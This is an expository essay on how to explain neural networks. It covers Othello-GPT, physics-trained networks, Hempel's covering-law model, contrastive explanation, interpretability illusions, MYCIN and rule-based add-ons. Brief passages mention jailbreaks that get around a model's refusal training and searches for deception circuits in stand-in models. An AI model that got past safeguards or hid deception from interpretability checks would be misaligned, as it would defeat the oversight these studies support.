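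However, a record of the board alone is not a theory of Othello. A covering-law explanation of why a move is legal combines particular facts, the positions of the discs, with a law, the rule about trapping discs. The interventions show that the network uses the facts, but they do not show whether it applies one rule to them or many.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 (a pseudonym) and three others that found a "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT. One such heuristic might be "If D3 is mine, E3 is yours and F3 is empty, F3 is legal." A set of 960 of these, one for each starting square, direction and length of line, would pick out every legal move. A network that stored all 960 would make only legal moves without containing the general rule from which they follow. The set would be a patchwork like Freeborn's, except that each heuristic in it is exactly true.

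Nanda and colleagues found other signs that Othello-GPT has more than one way of finding legal moves. If it always computed the board first and the legal moves afterwards, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appear first, and this becomes more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Even so, altering the network's representation of the board in these late positions changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

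Vafa and colleagues also took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board, as if the networks kept only as much of the position as they needed to predict legal moves. But learning to predict moves did help with new tasks. After the same fine-tuning, transformers trained on Othello identified which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for untrained ones. The training had given them something more general than a list of legal moves, even if it wasn't a complete board.

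Compared with the conditions for an internal theory, the results look like this:

| | Quantities | General relations | One structure behind many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare networks | Not examined | Two of six conditions missing until the data changed | Not examined |
| Vafa's orbit network | Force decodable, use untested | No single force law after fine-tuning | Not shown |
| Liu's two-position network | Force decodable almost exactly, use untested | Fits Newton's law for one sun | Not tested by intervention |
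| Othello-GPT | Board decodable and used | Possibly many local rules | Board state affects many moves, but there seem to be other routes |

None of these teams looked for anything inside a network that marks where its relations stop holding, which is another of the conditions.

### Designing networks to learn mechanisms

Some researchers think it is a mistake to train a network only to predict and then hope to find a theory inside. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, propose building networks around mechanisms from the start. They define a mechanism as a pair (V, f), where V is a set of entities with their properties and f is the activity that changes them. For a pendulum, V would include the string's length and the local gravity, and f would be the way they make the weight swing. The network would have a library of mechanisms and combine them to account for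 new observations, adding to the library only when necessary.

Posner and colleagues repeat the flagpole objection to the DN model but still accept laws, which they treat as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope. They think a good library should account for the most observations with the fewest mechanisms, which is close to Kitcher's standard for unification.

Posner and colleagues support their proposal with the mixed results of searches inside scientific networks. In ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, researchers have found features that match known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. In Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from the activity of genes in single cells, the internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. Both models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the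 effects of interfering with a cell. Posner and colleagues consider the orbit experiment the starkest case and say its networks consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. That is too strong as a general claim, because the work by Internò and by Liu shows that the outcome depends on both the test and the training.

Liu's experiment gives the proposal some support, because a restriction during training did change what the network learned. But the researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require two. Vafa and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network after building Newton's laws of motion into it. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for gene regulation. The hardest test of Posner and colleagues' blueprint will be a subject whose mechanisms the designers don't already know.

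### Large models that can write a theory down

Large language models are a different case, because their training text includes physics. Vafa and colleagues tested three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values without saying that the numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. The test was small and newer models have replaced all three, but it suggests that a network trained on text containing a law can still fail to apply the law when nobody names it.

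*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether language models can work out the laws of invented worlds. The model chooses experiments, receives the results, and then writes a law as a computer program. In one of these worlds, the attraction between two particles falls off with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r², and a uniform force also pushes everything north. With a budget of 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the 1/r attraction but missed the northward force, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10.

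This was a single run, and it reveals little about the model's internals. But the program is an explicit theory from which anyone can deduce how particles will move. It implies that a lone particle at rest will stay still, but in that world the particle would start moving north.

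## Why do explanations fail when the domain is not stated?

One photograph in Holmberg's study showed a male mallard and two females. The classifier, ResNet50, labelled the photograph "drake", the word for a male duck. Highlighting tools can show which parts of the picture affected the label, such as the coloured head or the shape of the tail, but they don't explain why the label refers to the male when two of the three birds are female. Holmberg argues that nobody can explain this without first stating the system's domain and purpose. Until then, he thinks, explanations of its outputs can help engineers improve the classifier but can't help anyone else decide what to do.

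He used photographs of animals and headgear because anyone can judge whether a label for such things is right. Eight of the ten participants were students and two were AI researchers, and he interviewed six of them. For each photograph they saw the classifier's answer, could try four or five highlighting tools, and picked the ones they found useful. The simplest tool, Occlusion, covers one square of the picture at a time and measures how much this matters to the answer. Two others, Layer GradCAM and Guided GradCAM, use the activity in the network's later layers. The participants made 64 assessments of animals and 115 of headgear, and their choices divided like this:

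| Tool | Animals | Headgear |
|---|---|---|
| Layer GradCAM | 38% | 36% |
| Guided GradCAM | 35% | 27% |
| Occlusion | 19% | 29% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7% | 5% |
| Gradient SHAP | not offered | 3% |

These figures measure only how useful each tool seemed compared with the others. If the participants had found all the tools equally useful, or equally useless, each tool would have received 25 per cent for animals and 20 per cent for headgear. Holmberg didn't test whether the highlighted areas determined the label, or whether people could predict the classifier's answers better after seeing them. The gap between 38 and 35 per cent is only a few choices. His conclusion that some tools seem better than others for photographs of this kind is about as strong as the figures justify.

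A study this small can show that a difficulty exists, but not how common it is. Holmberg hadn't told the participants which labels the classifier could choose from, and he reports that this caused some confusion. Two of them used the tools to work out that the classifier, which had labelled a horse "Great Dane", had no class for horses. They could do so only because they already knew what horses and dogs look like.

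When nobody specifies a domain, an explanation can leave unstated the range of cases in which it is supposed to hold, the set of alternatives from which the answer came, or how people will use it. The photograph of the ducks raises all three issues, but they cause different problems and need different remedies.

### What is the explanation for?

Holmberg distinguishes how-questions from why-questions. An answer to a how-question connects the system's input with its output, as the highlighting tools do. An answer to a why-question should be something a person can act on in the real world. This usage is unusual, because we can also answer "Why did the classifier output 'drake'?" by citing pixels and weights. His distinction is about what people want to do with the answer.

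The label "drake" is good enough for someone who only wants to find the holiday photographs with ducks in them, but a warden counting birds needs to know that there are three in the picture. If she asks why the classifier reported one drake, the most useful answer is that it gives each picture a single label and nobody designed it to count. She couldn't learn this from any highlighted area of the photograph.

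Holmberg uses "explanandum overlap" to mean how much of what needs explaining is available to both the person and the system. He thinks the overlap is large for medical scans, where doctor and network examine the same image, and small for an image search for "freedom" or "gender", because pictures show little of what those words mean. So he expects highlighting tools to be most useful for scans, microscope images and satellite photographs. But the overlap also depends on the task. A radiologist who wants to identify a shadow on a scan needs little besides the scan, but a doctor deciding on treatment also needs the patient's history.

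In their review, Holmberg and colleagues adopt the psychologist Denis Hilton's definition of explanation, in which someone explains something to someone. They find it hard to imagine automatically generated explanations that are valid for people in general, without restrictions on the domain or context. The covering-law model doesn't include a listener, since whether premises entail a conclusion doesn't depend on who is asking. A DN explanation of the label "drake" can therefore meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and still be useless to the warden. Stating what an explanation is for helps us choose among correct explanations, but it doesn't make any of them correct.

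### Why this rather than what?

The philosopher Peter Lipton once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy answered that he was full. This may explain why he threw the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he hadn't left it on his plate. Buijsman takes the example from Lipton's book on explanation, and reports wide agreement among philosophers that explanations answer questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" The alternatives are called the contrast class, and he points out that current tools for explaining networks don't let users specify one.

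A made-up classifier shows why this matters. Suppose that g is 1 if a picture contains a green head and 0 if it doesn't, and that w is 1 if it contains water and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier calculates three scores and outputs the label with the highest:

```
drake    =  3g + 2w
goose    =       2w + 1
peacock  =  3g      + 1
```

For the mallards, g and w are both 1, so the scores are 5 for "drake", 3 for "goose" and 4 for "peacock". The score for "drake" exceeds the score for "goose" by 3g − 1. The water cancels out, so the green head explains why the label is "drake" rather than "goose". The score for "drake" exceeds the score for "peacock" by 2w − 1, so the water explains why the label is "drake" rather than "peacock". A tool that highlights everything that raises the score for "drake" would mark both the head and the pond, and the user couldn't tell which of them answers her question.

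We can handle this within the covering-law model by writing the contrast into the explanandum. "The score for 'drake' is higher than the score for 'goose'" follows from the formulas and g = 1, whatever w is. "The score for 'drake' is higher than the score for 'peacock'" follows from the formulas and w = 1, whatever g is. Each deduction leaves out the fact that is irrelevant to its question, while the deduction from all the inputs includes both facts.

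The philosopher van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, went further and argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, not an argument. He began with simpler questions, such as "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or did you wear the white one?" The two direct answers, one for each hat, both imply that the person wore one of them, so the question presupposes this. If she wore neither, she should deny the presupposition, a reply he calls a correction.

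Classifying a picture in Holmberg's study amounts to answering the question "Which of these thousand classes does the picture show?", which presupposes that it shows one of them. Holmberg reports that "horse" was not on the list. If so, the right response to the picture of the horse was to correct the question with "none of these", but the classifier could only output classes from the list.

This also affects which why-questions we can answer about the horse. We can't explain why the animal is a Great Dane rather than a beagle, because it isn't a Great Dane. But we can use the scores to explain why the classifier output "Great Dane" rather than "beagle". It couldn't have output "horse" for any photograph, because "horse" isn't on its list of labels.

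Newer systems are less restricted. With CLIP, which matches pictures with text, the user writes the list of labels and can add "horse" without retraining the network. A chatbot that accepts pictures can answer with a full sentence, such as "There are three mallards on a pond." The alternatives depend on the person asking, so she has to make her question clear.

AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, a summary of van Fraassen's chapter, lists three things that identify a why-question: its topic, its contrast class and a relevance relation, which settles what kind of fact counts as an answer. Van Fraassen illustrates why context matters with a story about a tower. Its owner says the shadow is so long because the tower is 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth. A maid later says he built it where he had killed a woman he loved, and made it that high so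 that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first told her he loved her. In her account the shadow explains the height, which reverses the flagpole example.

A defender of causal explanation can reply that the cause still comes first, because the owner wished for a long shadow before the tower was built. That seems right, but the wish is not part of the geometry. Two people who accept the same law and measurements can still need different facts if they are asking different questions.

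### How far does the explanation reach?

The pendulum formula holds only for small swings. When someone pulls the weight to one side, gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to the sine of the angle. Physicists get the simple formula by replacing the sine with the angle itself, measured in radians, which makes hardly any difference for small angles. But an angle of 60 degrees is 1.047 radians, and its sine is only 0.866. The real pull there is 17 per cent weaker than the approximation gives, so the pendulum takes longer to return than the formula predicts.

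Newton's mechanics also implies how much longer. The true period is the formula's period divided by M, where M is the arithmetic–geometric mean of 1 and the cosine of half the angle. To find M for 60 degrees, we start with 1 and 0.8660. Their ordinary average is 0.9330 and the square root of their product is 0.9306. Averaging these two gives 0.9318, and further rounds don't change the first four digits. A one-metre pendulum therefore takes 2.006/0.9318 = 2.15 seconds, about 7 per cent longer than the formula gives. Other angles give these results:

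| Widest angle | True period of a one-metre pendulum | Excess over the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.01 s | 0.2% |
| 30° | 2.04 s | 1.7% |
| 60° | 2.15 s | 7.3% |
| 90° | 2.37 s | 18% |

The student's network returns 2.0 seconds for a one-metre pendulum at all these angles, because length is its only input. She could record the angles and train a new network with angle as a second input, but she would first need a reason to suspect that it matters. A physicist can deduce the effect of angle before anyone has tried a wide swing.

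Woodward's account of explanation shows why someone has to state the range. As Buijsman sets it out, an explanation needs a general statement connecting two quantities and the actual value of one of them. The statement must also give the right result for at least one other value of that quantity. The pendulum formula meets these conditions for changes in length, and so does the student's network within the lengths she measured. But Buijsman notes that the conditions are minimal, because one other value is enough. Neither the formula nor the network meets them for a change from a 10-degree swing to a 60-degree one.

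### Sufficient reasons under different domains

Holmberg also asked participants to sort the features in the animal photographs into necessary features, sufficient features and accidental associations. Most found the task puzzling and the categories debatable, perhaps partly because the domain was not stated. Tusks are sufficient to identify an elephant among zebras and lions, but not if the domain also includes walruses.

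Computer scientists can be exact about this, since the definition of a sufficient reason mentions a domain. In the two-unit network, the score was

max(0, 2a − b) − 3·max(0, b − 1) + 0.5

and any score above 0 gave "yes". With a and b each allowed to range from 0 to 2, the only sufficient reason for the "yes" at a = 1 and b = 1 was b = 1. Now imagine that the network belongs to a bank. Let a be the number of years that someone has been a customer, up to two, and b the number of years she has been in arrears. Nobody can be in arrears for longer than she has been a customer, so b is never greater than a.

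Under this restriction, a = 1 guarantees a "yes". If a is 1, then b is at most 1, so the second term is 0. The first term is 2 − b, which is at least 1, so the score is at least 1.5. We still need to fix one of the values, because a = 2 and b = 2 are permitted and give a score of −0.5. This makes a = 1 a sufficient reason, and b = 1 is still one too. If the bank also turned away anyone more than a year in arrears before running the network, b could never exceed 1. Every permitted input would then give "yes", and we wouldn't need to fix either value.

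| Permitted inputs | Sufficient reasons for "yes" at a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|
| a and b anywhere from 0 to 2 | b = 1 |
| b never greater than a | a = 1; b = 1 |
| b never greater than a or than 1 | Nothing needs fixing |

The network, the input and the output are the same in all three rows. A bank that tells the applicant "You were approved because you have been a customer for a year" is right in the second row and wrong in the first. If a clerk enters a = 1 and b = 2 by mistake, the score is −2.5, so the guarantee fails. The restriction on b is a premise of the explanation, and the deduction is invalid without it.

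The restriction is much harder to state for images. If the domain includes every possible setting of the pixels, most of it looks like television static, and a sufficient reason has to guarantee the label even when the other pixels are static. Restricting the domain to photographs of birds would allow smaller sufficient reasons, but nobody can write down which pixel settings are photographs of birds, and we would hardly need the classifier if we could.

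### Interpretations that fail on new data

Researchers can also leave out the range when they describe what part of a network does. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a clear case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, a language model from Google, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Researchers often call each position in the list a neuron, and they look at the sentences that give a neuron its highest values to find out what it responds to.

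Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The network was the same in all three tests. Someone who had used only the Quora questions might have concluded that neuron 221 detects questions about songs.

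The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection, averaging 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The annotators also found patterns just as often when a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers replaced the single neuron. A convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a particular function.

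This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so they lie close together in the space that these lists define. The four collections mostly occupy different regions of this space. Whichever direction we move in, the sentences at the edge of a collection's region tend to resemble each other. The same direction leads to a different edge in another collection.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence of interpreting neurons. It studies neurons that make one particular next token more likely, and these should do the same thing in any context. The prompts came from a large mixture of sources, and each neuron's top prompts in the experiments came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Testing on varied data gives us evidence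 over a wider range, but we still need to state what that range is.

A description can also fail on new data even if it predicts the network's behaviour almost perfectly on familiar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. After "([" the next closing bracket must be "]", so the network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The training strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

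Researchers often simplify such a network to interpret it. Friedman and colleagues reduced the lists of numbers that determine where the network directs its attention to the few directions in which those lists varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or an even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original network needed for new patterns.

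Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend only to the bracket with the highest attention score. The simplified network matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified one slightly more often. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

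Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to complete Java programs. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was greatest for tasks that require precise copying, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. When they simplified one component that seems to do this copying, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. All of these networks were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger.

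"This component matches brackets by whether their depth is odd or even" could serve as a law in an explanation of the network's outputs. It gives the right result for familiar strings but not for some others. If a researcher adds "for strings like those in training", the counterexamples no longer refute the statement, but she can't use it for new patterns. Like the student with a wide-swinging pendulum, she knows where she has tested the statement but not how far beyond that it holds.

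Recent work treats the domain as part of the claim. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are measuring, which changes to the network they have tried, and which other hypotheses would fit the same evidence.

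Their main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If changing a pattern of activity changes how often the model refuses, researchers may conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions they tested. They may not conclude that the pattern is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two pieces of iron, only one of which is magnetised. People can look at them, weigh them and pick them up without finding the difference, which only another magnet will reveal. Likewise, a test can only separate hypotheses that predict different results in it.

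The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, so it relies on failures that others have found. It cites a 2024 study of circuits that became unreliable when the data changed. In another study it cites, a probe decoded a concept accurately, but altering the activity in the same direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

The issue becomes practical when researchers look for something dangerous in a network and don't find it. They often search a simpler model that stands in for the network, because the original is too hard to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a stand-in may contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in, they can conclude only that the stand-in doesn't have one. To conclude that the original is safe, they also need the premise that the two work alike in the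 cases that matter.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Users need a written statement of a network's domain partly because, according to Holmberg, networks can't flag inputs outside their domain without human help. A standard classifier has to divide all its probability among the labels on its list, so it gives a label even to a picture of something entirely new.

The probabilities contain some information about whether a label is wrong. When ResNet50 labelled a Komodo dragon as a kind of snake, it gave that label a probability of only 24 per cent. But it labelled a top hat "cowboy hat" with a probability of 51 per cent. A rule that rejected every label below 50 per cent would have caught the first mistake but not the second.

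Engineers can also add a separate program that compares each new input with the training data and flags outliers. Buijsman accepts that such programs are useful, but objects that they can't distinguish outliers that a network handles sensibly from those on which it makes a gross mistake. For example, a program that flags any length above two metres would flag a ten-metre pendulum both for the segment network, whose answer is far too high, and for the root network, whose answer is right. To know which answer to trust, someone has to look inside the networks or time a ten-metre pendulum.

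The check would also miss a one-metre pendulum swinging through 60 degrees, because its length is ordinary and the angle isn't among the inputs. No program that examines only the inputs can detect a change in a variable that isn't one of them.

### Laws with unstated conditions

One objection is that laws of nature also have unstated conditions, so this can't be a special defect of networks. Hempel himself came to emphasise such conditions. In *Provisoes* (1988), he imagined someone breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the halves near each other on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will turn to form a straight line. But a strong magnetic field nearby or a draught would prevent this, and the theory doesn't imply that these are absent. The prediction needs the further premise that nothing else is turning the magnets, which Hempel called a proviso.

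Astronomers also need a proviso to predict the motion of the planets from Newton's laws. They have to assume that the only significant forces on the planets are their gravitational attraction to each other and the Sun. Hempel stressed that nobody can attach a proviso to a theory once and for all. Each proviso concerns a particular application of the theory, and asserts that no relevant factors are present in that case besides those already taken into account.

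This weakens Holmberg's demand for a falsifiable theory. If the magnets don't line up, the theory may be false or there may have been a draught. Hempel concluded that observations normally can't refute even a comprehensive theory unless we also assume that its provisos hold, such as that no draught moved the magnets. By that standard, a network's failure outside its domain counts no more against an explanation of the network than the magnets' failure to line up in a draught counts against the theory of magnetism.

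We can't avoid provisos by making the laws statistical. To say that the halves line up in 95 per cent of cases, we would need to know how often draughts and stray fields occur. That depends on where people do the experiment, and the theory of magnetism doesn't cover it.

Statements about a network's accuracy have the same weakness. Holmberg cites an error rate below 5 per cent for ResNet50 in a well-known competition, but his participants judged only 60 per cent of its answers about animals and 55 per cent of those about headgear to be right. The comparison is rough, because he picked some difficult pictures and competition answers count as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. But a photograph of ducks on a pond belongs to many classes at once, including competition pictures, animal pictures and pictures with several birds. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing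 between these classes the reference-class problem. The choice matters for an IS explanation of why a label was right, because a law with a probability of 95 per cent might meet Hempel's standard and one with 60 per cent does not. Under Hempel's requirement to use everything known about the case, we should choose a narrow class, but we often have no figures for the narrowest classes.

The objection is correct that unstated conditions are normal in science, but there is still a difference, which Hempel's discussion helps locate. Some philosophers regard theories as mere instruments for calculating new observations from old ones. Hempel replied that such an instrument would need instructions for when to use it, and that nobody could write them in observational terms alone. For example, instructions to exclude stray magnetic fields would have to use the theoretical term "magnetic field".

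A network is almost an instrument of this kind. A manual for ResNet50 might begin, "Use only on photographs that show one main object, of a kind on the list." The pond breaks the first part of this rule, and the horse breaks the second. The rule is written in terms such as "photograph" and "object", but the classifier's inputs are pixel values.

Manuals of this kind are also hard to finish. A manual for the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark should have warned users about the watermark, but nobody knew of the problem until Lapuschkin and colleagues found it. Astronomers can cover disturbances they haven't thought of, because Newton's second law is about the *total* force on a body. The condition "no other significant forces act on the planets" excludes every disturbance that could matter, whatever its source, and astronomers know what would make it false. Someone writing the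 manual for a classifier can add "and nothing else about the picture is misleading", but without a theory of what misleads the classifier, this condition only makes the manual trivially true.

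## Can an explicit theory be added to a network that lacks one?

People who use a network that lacks a theory can try to supply one. The student could tape a card with the pendulum formula to her computer. When the network returns 2.0 seconds for a one-metre pendulum, she can derive the same figure from the card. This explains why the pendulum takes 2.0 seconds, but not why the network returned 2.0, because the network would still return 2.0 if someone changed the formula on the card to T = 3√L.

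Statements added to a network explain an output only if they describe what produced it. Deducing the same number from them is not enough. Engineers have more serious methods than a card, but several of those methods have the same weakness.

### Programs made of written rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by experts, and it had no neural network. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a staining test result), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

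Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient had not caught it in hospital, there would be strong evidence that it was one of the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again brought up the rule for which the program needed that conclusion. The doctor could also type HOW to see which rules or which of the doctor's own answers had established a fact.

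These explanations are better than the card. MYCIN used the same rules to reach its conclusions and to explain them, so a change to a rule could change both. Anyone who had the rules and the doctor's answers could deduce what the program would print.

MYCIN's rules explained much less about medicine. William Clancey discovered this when he built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. The main example in his *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason, so it could not answer a student who asked why the rule held.

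Someone who knows the reason for the rule can work out when to make an exception. If a child has a deadly infection that no other drug will cure, curing it matters more than avoiding stained teeth. Someone who knows the reason can also extend the rule to cases it doesn't mention. Teeth begin to form before birth, so they have grounds for caution about giving the drug to pregnant women. A student who knows only the rule can't deduce either conclusion, much as the pendulum formula alone doesn't imply that it will fail for wide swings.

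Other reasons were missing too. MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had been entered first. Another rule applied only to alcoholics over 17 because the experts assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but the program didn't record that assumption.

The rating of 0.8 resembles the r in Hempel's statistical schema, but it may not be a probability alone, which is what an IS explanation needs. Clancey reports that the ratings in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider before choosing a treatment. An improbable but deadly infection could therefore get a higher rating than its probability warranted.

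Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed either. Some of the justifications they did give were false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation, so it would fail Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be true.

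Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer thought that a justification proved a rule correct. He called it a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps people see why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it. Such a rationale can explain why the rule is in the program even if the rule is medically unsound.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found a similar gap in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, but the program could print only the step, not this reason for it. The programmers needed this fact to write the program, but the program could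 run without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

One remedy is to store a sentence of explanation beside each step. Swartout objected that someone could change the code and forget to change the sentence, and the card has the same flaw. His own system, described more fully in Swartout (1983), *XPLAIN*, started from the theory instead. He gave an automatic programmer causal facts about digitalis and principles for treating patients with it. It used these to write large parts of the dosage program and recorded how it had derived them. To justify a step, the system looked up the facts and principles in that record. Because the theory had helped to produce the code, it could explain both the medicine and the program's recommendation.

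Nobody can do the same for an ordinary trained network, because training doesn't derive the weights from medical principles. A full record of training would contain a vast number of small adjustments, each calculated to reduce the loss without reference to what calcium does to the heart.

### A rule base beside a learner

A more recent proposal leaves the learner unchanged and adds a separate set of rules. In *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025) base their system, NDR, on Hempel's DN schema. It has five layers. One contains experts' rules, and another contains a trained model that makes predictions. A reasoning engine checks whether each prediction follows from the rules and the facts of the case. If it does, another layer turns the rules into sentences, and the last layer shows them to the user.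 If it doesn't, the system displays a warning or requests more information.

They tested NDR on a standard German data set of 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 facts about each. The learner was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, and not a neural network, although they intend the framework for networks as well. They trained it on 700 applicants and wrote fifteen rules by hand, including these:

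```
L4   Anyone with more than two existing loans is high-risk.
L5   Anyone whose loan runs for over 12 months is not high-risk.
L8   Anyone who owns property is not high-risk.
```

The system correctly classified 97 per cent of the other 300 applicants as good or bad credit. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report that all 300 predictions were consistent with the rules and that at least one rule supported each prediction. Because the learner and the rules never disagreed, the experiment provides no evidence about how well the warnings work.

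The perfect consistency score is less impressive than it looks. A homeowner with three existing loans is high-risk under L4 but not under L8. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the rules would support either label for her. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that NDR cannot handle conflicting rules.

The rules also supported the wrong predictions, about nine of the 300. If "not high-risk" means the same as "good credit", and the applicants' details were correct, then at least one rule is false. If it means only that the applicant will probably turn out to be good credit, the rules need probabilities, which they don't have.

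Even true rules might not explain the prediction. In one passage of the paper, the forest predicts and the engine checks the prediction, but in another the engine makes the final decision. If the engine decides, the rules explain the output as MYCIN's rules did. If it only checks, the forest would have given the same label without the rules, so the deduction accompanies the output but doesn't explain it.

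In one of the paper's examples, the system classified an applicant as bad credit and cited the lack of a checking account. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino also ran LIME, a tool that estimates how much each input affected a prediction, and for this applicant it gave the largest negative weight to foreign-worker status. They prefer the system's explanation because it refers to banking norms. But LIME estimates, though only approximately, what affected the forest's prediction. If its estimate is right, the applicant could open a checking account and still get the same label. Changing each fact about the applicant in turn and rerunning the forest would have shown which ones affected the label.

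The comparison with LIME and four other methods consisted of reading their outputs for individual applicants, and the planned user study had not yet taken place. The forest's accuracy without the rules is not reported, so it is unclear whether the rules contributed to the 97 per cent.

An extension called eNDR is meant to handle continuous quantities and uncertainty. Hakizimana, in *Extended Nomological Deductive Reasoning (eNDR) for Transparent AI Outputs*, proposes writing laws as continuous functions. His example for the risk of heart disease is

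L(x) = blood pressure × age / (1 + age)

At age 40 the fraction is 0.976, and at age 80 it is 0.988. Doubling a patient's age therefore raises the result by only about 1 per cent, which can't be right as a law of heart disease, though Hakizimana offers it only as an illustration. He also defines an explanation as an integral over all the laws and conditions. This integral gives a total, whereas Hempel's explanations are arguments whose premises someone can check one by one. Hakizimana planned to test the extension on data from the long-running Framingham Heart Study, but the 2025 paper gives no results.

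### Formulas extracted from a network

The rules in NDR come from people. Symbolic regression, the search for short formulas that gave strange results for the orbit-trained transformer, can instead extract a theory from the network itself. It works much better when engineers have designed part of the network to correspond to part of the theory.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) describes a method of this kind, which for planets works roughly as follows:

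1. Treat each body as a point in a graph, and link every pair of bodies.
2. For each link, a small network called the edge function takes facts about the two bodies, such as their masses and the distance between them, and returns a "message".
3. Add up the messages that arrive at each body, and use the total to predict how the body will move.
4. Train the whole network until its predictions match the observed movements.
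5. Record many inputs and outputs of the edge function, and search for a short formula that connects them.

The design copies the structure of classical mechanics. A message plays the part of a force, and adding messages plays the part of combining forces. In step 5 the search program randomly combines operators, functions, constants and variables, keeps the combinations that fit best, and varies them again. Suppose that for one pair of bodies the edge function returns the numbers in the first row:

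| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge function | 12.1 | 2.9 | 0.76 |
| 12 − 3r | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 12/r | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 12/r² | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |

The last formula fits far better than the others. A longer one could match all three numbers exactly, but it would also reproduce the network's small errors. The search therefore has to balance accuracy against length.

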